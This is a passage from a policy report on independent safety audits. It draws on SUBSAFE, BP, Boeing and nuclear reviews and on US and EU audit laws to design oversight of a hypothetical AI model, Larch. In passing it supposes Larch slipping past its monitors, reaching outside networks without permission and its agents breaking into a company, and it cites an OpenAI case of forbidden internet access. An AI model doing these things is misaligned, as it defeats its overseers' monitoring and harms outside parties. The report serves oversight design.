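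The engineer Nancy Leveson describes SUBSAFE's audits in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). A certification audit examines one submarine, while a functional audit examines an organisation that works on submarines. A typical team has 20 to 30 people. About 80 percent come from SUBSAFE facilities around the country, and the rest from the headquarters of the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which builds and maintains the submarines. The audited organisation is expected to help make the report accurate. Auditors demand objective evidence that work was done, such as a test record, and do not accept an engineer's word for it.

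According to U.S. Navy slides, contractors and shipyards inspect their own work, local government officials check it, and headquarters audits both. After a major overhaul, a shipyard conducts an internal audit and NAVSEA conducts another with people from across the organisation, as DVIDS's *NNSY Auditors Answer the Call to Support the Corporate Special Emphasis Programs* explains. A minor overhaul needs only the internal audit.

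NAVSEA also audits its own managers. In 2024 and 2025, its SUBSAFE office examined the headquarters office that manages attack submarines. The Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026) reports that both audits rated the management office satisfactory but made 15 recommendations about failures to follow the rules. By April 2026, the office had completed 14 of them. The last concerned the storage of records with serial numbers, and NAVSEA had extended its deadline.

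Auditing headquarters matters because managers who never touch a submarine can still make it unsafe, for instance by losing the records that show which parts it contains. Similarly, a review that examined only the engineers who monitor Larch would miss a chief executive who ignored their warnings. But the auditors and the office they examined both belong to NAVSEA, so this is an internal audit with some separation. Leveson explains that SUBSAFE gives authority over safety, technical standards and project management to different people. A project manager can choose only among options the technical authority has already accepted.

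The deadlines for corrections are strict. In June 2023, a submarine squadron found that the SUBSAFE programme on the USS New Hampshire was below standard and listed six deficiencies. Two affected the submarine's safety certification, so the crew had to correct them before it next went to sea and report within 15 days. The crew had 60 days to report on the other four, and had to look for the cause of each of the six. It met both deadlines, and before the submarine left port, a checklist confirmed that no urgent corrections remained.

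The Inspector General concluded that this oversight was effective and that the Navy could have reasonable confidence in its submarines. The evidence that the oversight was effective is stronger than the evidence that the submarines were safe. The investigators examined three submarines available in port and read four maintenance files from two of them. The third had gone to sea before they could see its files.

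NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) suggested that the agency consider NAVSEA's way of checking compliance. An AI developer could also copy the layered checks and deadlines, but it would not have the same technical certainty. Engineers can test whether a valve holds back water at a given depth, but nobody yet knows all the ways Larch might get around its monitors.

### Why BP's audits failed to correct faults

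An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170 in March 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to set up an independent panel. James Baker, a former secretary of state, led the 11-member panel, which included Leveson, Glenn Erwin of the United Steelworkers union, and a retired admiral who had run the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme.

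The panel visited BP's five American refineries, interviewed hundreds of people and surveyed the workforce about safety. Technical consultants examined how each refinery controlled hazards such as fires and leaks. In its January 2007 report, the panel made ten recommendations, including better audits and closer supervision by the board.

BP had already been auditing its refineries, but the Baker Panel identified several reasons why the audits had not made them safe:

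- BP relied heavily on its own auditors, and the panel had doubts about their qualifications.
- They mainly checked whether the refineries had the management systems that the law required, rather than whether those systems worked.
- Senior managers paid limited attention to the findings.
- BP sometimes failed to correct faults promptly or to track the corrections until they were complete.

The same findings kept reappearing, which suggested to the panel that BP was treating symptoms instead of causes. Suppose a refinery inspects a pipe late because it has too few inspectors. Inspecting that pipe closes the finding, but the next inspection will also be late. Wahlström and colleagues reported recurring findings at nuclear plants as well. They suggested that findings might recur because they were too abstract to act on, because some reflected dilemmas without a good solution, or because staff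 were too busy. These explanations call for different remedies, so an AI developer should have to say why a problem came back before promising to fix it again.

BP was also reassured by its low rate of personal injuries. That rate mostly reflects common accidents such as falls, and is a poor measure of the risk of an explosion. An AI developer could make a similar mistake if it measured safety by how often customers complained about Larch.

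After the report, BP appointed Duane Wilson, a member of the panel, to monitor the company's progress for five years and report to the board. He already understood what the panel had wanted, which probably saved a lot of time. But he would also have been judging whether his own recommendations had worked, and a monitor who had not sat on the panel might have found it easier to say that a recommendation was mistaken.

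The follow-up did not solve everything. In October 2009, the American workplace safety regulator proposed fines of about $87 million, mostly for hazards at Texas City that it said BP had agreed to fix in 2005 but had not. BP disputed this and paid $50.6 million the following year to settle that part of the case. BP also operated the well involved in the Deepwater Horizon disaster, which shows how little a review of one division can guarantee about the rest of a company. The disaster is not evidence that the Baker Panel's recommendations failed, because the panel had examined only refineries.

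### The expert panel on Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020 the US Congress ordered a review of how Boeing managed safety. In January 2023 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, named 24 experts to carry it out. They came from the FAA, NASA, airlines, aerospace companies, universities and trade unions. One of them, the aerospace engineer Javier de Luis, had lost his sister in the second crash. His membership shows that a stakeholder can represent victims and have the expertise to judge the evidence.

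The panel read more than 4,000 pages of documents, studied seven surveys and conducted more than 250 interviews at six Boeing sites. In February 2024 it published 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety, and procedures that were complicated and kept changing. Many employees could not explain the safety system described in Boeing's documents. A reviewer who read only the documents would probably have thought much better of the company.

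The panel also looked at Boeing employees who check aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf, a position similar to that of an insider on a review team. Boeing had reorganised their work, which made it harder for managers to interfere. But the panel found that managers could still retaliate by influencing their salaries or moving them up the furlough list. A developer that copied Boeing's reorganisation could still leave its reviewers afraid of retaliation, so it would also have to protect their pay.

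In January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, part of the fuselage blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The panel's task did not include investigating the accident. The panel advised Boeing to produce an action plan within six months, but the FAA, which was also auditing Boeing's factories after the accident, demanded one within 90 days. Boeing delivered the plan at the end of May. Unlike the panel's members, the FAA could enforce its deadline by limiting how many aircraft Boeing built.

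### Do these reviews prevent accidents?

According to Leveson, the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years, but has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. If losses had continued at the old rate, the Navy would have expected to lose about 21 more by 2026. The probability of losing none would be less than one in a billion, so luck is a very poor explanation.

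It is much harder to show that the audits caused the drop in losses. The Navy also introduced new designs, better materials and stricter training, and many of the submarines it lost before 1963 were far more primitive. The Navy has lost one submarine since 1963, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. But investigators never established with certainty why it sank, and a single loss is not enough for a comparison.

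The record of nuclear power has the same problem. According to NucNet, the regulator put 90 of 95 American reactors in its highest category for 2025. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) attributes the improvement over the previous 20 years partly to INPO, but also to the companies' safety culture, a strong regulator, and the regulator's decision to concentrate on the largest risks. There is no comparison group of similar American plants without INPO reviews. INPO says that the industry has beaten its annual targets for reducing events that could lead to serious accidents, but INPO has an interest in showing that its own strategy works.

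Reviews also cannot prevent accidents whose causes lie outside their scope. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan and disabled its backup generators. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) now reviews plants more often, but according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) it still does not evaluate their design. More frequent reviews could improve how staff respond to a flood without anyone checking whether the generators are in the wrong place. According to EPRI Journal, some people in the industry complained after the accident that WANO's programmes varied between regions, and its London office began to oversee the programmes.

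Offshore audits began at the same time as a new regulator and other reforms, so a fall in accidents after 2010 would not show which change had worked. Researchers could learn more if companies adopted the same kind of review at different times, preferably in random order. They could then compare how often the same faults returned, which would take much less time than waiting for disasters. Several industries have found these reviews worth keeping after terrible accidents, but this is better evidence that the reviews are practical than that they save a particular number of lives.

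### A review for Larch's developer

Suppose Larch's developer wants to set up a mixed review. The invented numbers below illustrate how the choices might fit together.

The team has eight members. Five are outsiders: a leader, a specialist in AI evaluation, a security expert, an experienced interviewer and an accident investigator from aviation. Two are employees who work close to the monitors but did not design them, and one is a stakeholder nominated by a public emergency agency. The employees help the outsiders find and understand evidence, but two are too few to dominate the work, as employees could under the offshore rule. If each outsider works for 40 days at $3,000 a day, the main review costs $600,000 in fees. The developer also loses 80 days of work from people who understand its monitors, and it may have few such people.

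An outside body chooses the leader, who has no other ties to the developer and serves for two years. She has led safety reviews in another industry, and her deputy is the AI specialist. Her background makes her less likely to accept the AI industry's habits as normal, but she will need longer to learn how Larch works and may defer too much to her deputy. The team examines the chief executive's decisions and the safety department's work as well as the engineers' work, just as NAVSEA examines its own headquarters.

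A full review takes place every year, with one unannounced check at a random time in between. The leader can also start a review if:

- the developer is about to begin a major training run or use a much more capable model internally;
- a model reaches an outside network without permission;
- staff fail to pause a test within 30 minutes of a severe alert that they have not shown to be false;
- an employee reports a serious problem and the leader finds the report credible; or
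- the developer misses a deadline for correcting a serious fault.

A similar list at OpenAI would have allowed a review in late May, when staff first saw forbidden internet access, if one of them had told the leader. Employees must therefore be able to contact her directly. However, extra reviews will interrupt people who are already busy, and some of the reviews will find nothing.

The five outsiders decide on the findings by majority vote. The stakeholder votes with them on whether a risk is tolerable, and a tie means it is judged intolerable. Any voting member can publish a dissent of up to 1,000 words, and the developer can redact only what it could redact from the main report. The two employees do not vote, because they would be judging their own company. They send any objections to the leader, who must answer them in the report without naming anyone. Readers may still guess who objected,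 so the employees also need protection from retaliation. Published dissents could confuse some readers and give the company's critics something to quote, but without them a majority could suppress a correct warning.

The deadlines depend on the danger:

| Fault | Immediate response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Could allow serious harm now | Developer stops the affected activity | Before the activity restarts |
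| Breaks the safety framework without immediate danger | A named manager writes a plan within 15 days | 60 days |
| Shows that the framework itself is too weak | The board receives the finding directly | 90 days to change the framework or publish a reason for refusing |

The offshore rules let any worker stop a job that poses an imminent danger, but only one designated person can restart it, who must record the decision in writing. Larch's developer adopts the same rule for its tests, and its designated person also needs the leader's confirmation before restarting anything the review has stopped.

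Stopping work could easily cost more than the review. If idle computers and delayed work cost $1 million a day, four unnecessary three-day stops a year would cost $12 million, or 20 times the fees for the main review. The developer can reduce this cost by stopping only the affected test, but it must then be sure that the fault does not affect anything else. It should not make alerts less sensitive to save money, because the monitors would be more likely to miss a real attempt to escape.

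Six months after each full review, the leader returns for a week with one colleague who did not take part in it. They check a random sample of the corrections the developer says it has completed and count how many of the original faults have come back. If a fault has returned, the manager responsible must explain its cause to the board before proposing another correction. The return visit costs another $30,000 in fees and may show that some of the leader's own recommendations did not work.

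## Whether a mixed team meets legal requirements for an independent audit

Larch's developer might hope one review will both improve its safety processes and satisfy the law. Suppose it is choosing between two kinds of team. In an outsider-led team, an evaluation firm signs the report and the developer's engineers only supply evidence. In a joint team, three engineers and three people from the firm all sign the report.

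Lawmakers have mostly written rules for independent auditors rather than for mixed teams, so applying the rules to either team takes some interpretation.

| Rule | Status | Is a review compulsory? | How often | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Yes, for large frontier developers | Every year | The developer, state officials and, in shortened form, the public |
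| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by 2028 | No | No set interval | Not specified |
| California AB 1405 | Law; auditors must register from 2029 | No, it regulates auditors | No set interval | The audited company |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before Congress | It would be | Every year, plus ongoing assessment of the largest developers | Federal officials, some state officials and, for the yearly audit, the public |
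| White House Accord | Voluntary agreement | No | No set interval | A committee of the company's board |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary code | Only for developers that sign | Outside tests of most new models; self-assessment every year | The EU's AI Office |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | In force | Yes, for very large online platforms and search engines | At least every year | The platform, regulators and the public |

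### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Each large developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have similar transparency laws but do not require audits.

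Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. In Skadden's summary, the audit covers all of the developer's duties under the Act and its internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) refers only to the section on safety frameworks. The difference would matter if Larch's developer followed its framework but reported a breach to the state too late. An auditor would have to record the delay under the broader reading but might ignore it under the narrower one.

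The standard for passing is also vague. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied". If engineers had to pause each of 300 tests within 30 minutes and did so 290 times, two competent auditors could disagree about whether that was substantial compliance, especially if one of the ten late pauses had led to a break-in.

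Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, describes an exception for the auditor's fee, as long as it does not depend on the result. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic. It is less clear whether a large commercial partnership, such as Accenture's with Anthropic, counts as a financial interest.

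An engineer employed by Larch's developer cannot be its independent auditor, but she may be able to assist one. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which in American financial audits allow internal auditors to help under supervision. Nobody has settled how far that permission extends to an audit of AI safety, a field with few accepted standards.

The auditor's report must describe any failure to comply. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary. According to a fact sheet on the law from Carahsoft, a technology reseller, the developer must also publish a redacted report and send the findings to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A report of non-compliance would therefore reach the attorney general, who can take the company to court, but publishing it would not stop the developer from releasing Larch.

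The law also gives insiders some protection. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to any employee who reports a concern, and give directors a summary of reports every quarter. An engineer who helps the auditors could use this channel if her manager told her to withhold a record.

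### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency must publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI systems, but no developer has to hire one.

*SB 813* (2026), as published by GovBuddy, requires the agency to consider whether each organisation reaches its conclusions free from the assessed company's control. The organisation may accept a fee at market rates, but not one that depends on the result. The outsider-led team could probably meet these criteria, but the joint team would have great difficulty because the developer's employees would share control of the conclusions.

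Under an earlier draft, if someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. The final law protects developers much less, treating an audit as relevant evidence that does not decide the case. This partly answers Scholl's worry that lenient auditors could sell companies protection from liability, though a favourable audit may still influence a jury.

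Developers will also have some influence over the criteria for their auditors, because the agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know which checks are practical, but they share an interest in keeping the checks easy.

AB 1405 is stricter about individual auditors. From 2029, nobody may conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not check their own work or have relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not negotiate for a job with the audited company during the audit. They also may not assign anyone to the audit who had material responsibility for its subject while working for that company in the previous 12 months.

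The engineer who left Larch's developer six months ago would therefore have to wait another six before auditing her old team's monitors, though a former payroll clerk would not have to wait. The ban on job negotiations would also apply to cases like the one Bak-Coleman criticised, in which a METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, if the evaluation counted as a covered audit.

A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so a voluntary compliance review would probably count. The yearly procedural check that Anthropic commissions could then require a registered auditor. A developer's self-assessment probably would not count, because the law defines an auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party. The joint team's work falls somewhere between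 the two, and calling it a "review" would not determine whether it counts as a covered audit.

Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards instead. This exception covers an accounting firm's partners and employees but does not mention subcontractors. If an accounting firm hired evaluation specialists, as Homewood and colleagues suggest, the specialists might need to register separately.

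The auditor gives the company a report that lists each fault and any important evidence she could not see. AB 1405 does not require the company to publish the report or correct the faults. Its penalties apply to auditors, whom the state can remove from the register for breaking the rules.

### A federal bill with two kinds of review

The FRONTIER Act would require a compliance audit and, for the largest companies, an adequacy review. Representatives from both parties introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action in early September. OpenAI has endorsed the bill's requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

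A developer would need a yearly compliance audit if it had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. As in Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. For companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, a licensed verification organisation would also continually assess whether their safeguards were good enough. It could demand unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

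To be licensed under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verification organisation would have to show that it is independent of the whole AI industry, not just of one developer. Rival developers would almost certainly fail this requirement, so Musk's suggestion that companies review one another would not satisfy it. An evaluator that receives free computing from several developers might also fail. A federal official would have to settle such cases in regulations within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

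Safeguards would be adequate if a model's benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. Suppose Larch would save 1,000 lives a year but had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing a million people. That is an average of 100 deaths a year, so a simple calculation would favour keeping Larch in use. The bill would leave this judgement to a private organisation, and many of the people at risk might disagree.

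An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It would have a defence if it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. The risk of losing the licence would give assessors a reason to be strict even though the developer hires them. But the defence could also encourage them to list every conceivable fault, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

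If the assessors thought a catastrophe was imminent, they would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a full one. Breaking the audit rules, for example by failing to hire an auditor, could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day.

The bill would also override state laws on the same subject, including, according to Trahan's summary, SB 315. If Congress passed it before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin.

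### Voluntary commitments in Washington and Europe

The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". An independent committee of each company's board would receive the reports and make sure the company corrected any faults, according to the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

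The accord is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out. It also sets no common method for the assessments, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The outsider-led team would satisfy the accord's promise. Because the accord does not define independence, Larch's developer could claim that the joint team satisfied it too. However, half the authors would be judging their own employer, so the joint team would fit better as part of the internal team's work.

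The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it helps developers show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to let qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches for evaluators and cannot find any. These tests cover the models, not the company's processes.

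The code leaves more of the process review to the developer. At least once a year, the developer must assess whether its safety framework is adequate and whether it has followed that framework. Either team could contribute to that assessment, and the joint team might be particularly useful because its engineers know where staff depart from the written rules. But a report those engineers helped write would not replace the independent tests.

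### An audit rule already in force

Europe has more experience with compulsory audits in a related field. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks its service creates.

An auditing firm must not have sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. If the same rule applied to AI developers, a consultant who designed Larch's alert system could not audit it the following year. The firm also may not accept a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same company under the Act for more than ten consecutive years. Ten years is a generous limit, because an auditor may grow more lenient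 as she gets to know a company.

Insiders have a clear but limited role, essentially the same as in the outsider-led arrangement. The company must give auditors access to its data and premises and answer their questions, while the auditors form the opinion.

If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditors recommend corrections. The company has one month to explain how it will carry them out, or to justify refusing and describe what it will do instead. It must also publish the audit report, with confidential information removed if necessary.

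Large accounting firms wrote most of the first reports, which appeared in late 2024. Many listed particular duties that platforms had failed to meet, which shows that auditors can publicly criticise a company that chooses and pays them. But without repeat checks like those in the Gujarat experiment, readers cannot tell how many failures the auditors missed.

### The two teams at Larch's developer

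The outsider-led team could satisfy most of these rules if its firm had the right registration and no prohibited ties. The joint team would mainly be useful for voluntary or internal work.

| Rule | Outsider-led team | Joint team |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably acceptable | Almost certainly not |
| California SB 813 | Acceptable if the state designates the firm | Very unlikely |
| California AB 1405 | Acceptable if the firm registers | Probably not, if its work counts as a covered audit |
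| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Probably acceptable | Almost certainly not |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Acceptable only if the firm has a federal licence | No |
| White House Accord | Acceptable | Unclear |
| EU code of practice | Acceptable for outside tests of models | Useful only for the developer's self-assessment |
| Article 37, if it covered AI developers | Acceptable | No |

An audit signed by an outside firm would not meet a legal requirement for independence if the developer's engineers chose the evidence and rewrote the conclusions. AB 1405, for example, requires auditors to exercise independent judgement, and the firm could hardly claim to have done so.

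A stakeholder's relationship with the developer might disqualify it as an auditor. If Larch's agents had broken into a company and that company was suing the developer, the lawsuit might count under AB 1405 as an interest that impairs objectivity. A hospital that buys Larch has a business relationship with the developer, and it is unclear under the law whether that alone would disqualify it. Either the company or the hospital could suggest questions or give evidence without helping to write the audit findings.

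Larch's developer could also use both teams. The joint team might review the monitors in spring and help engineers fix the faults, and an independent auditor could retest a sample in autumn. The auditor would have to come from another firm, because AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating assessments they materially helped to design or carry out for the company.
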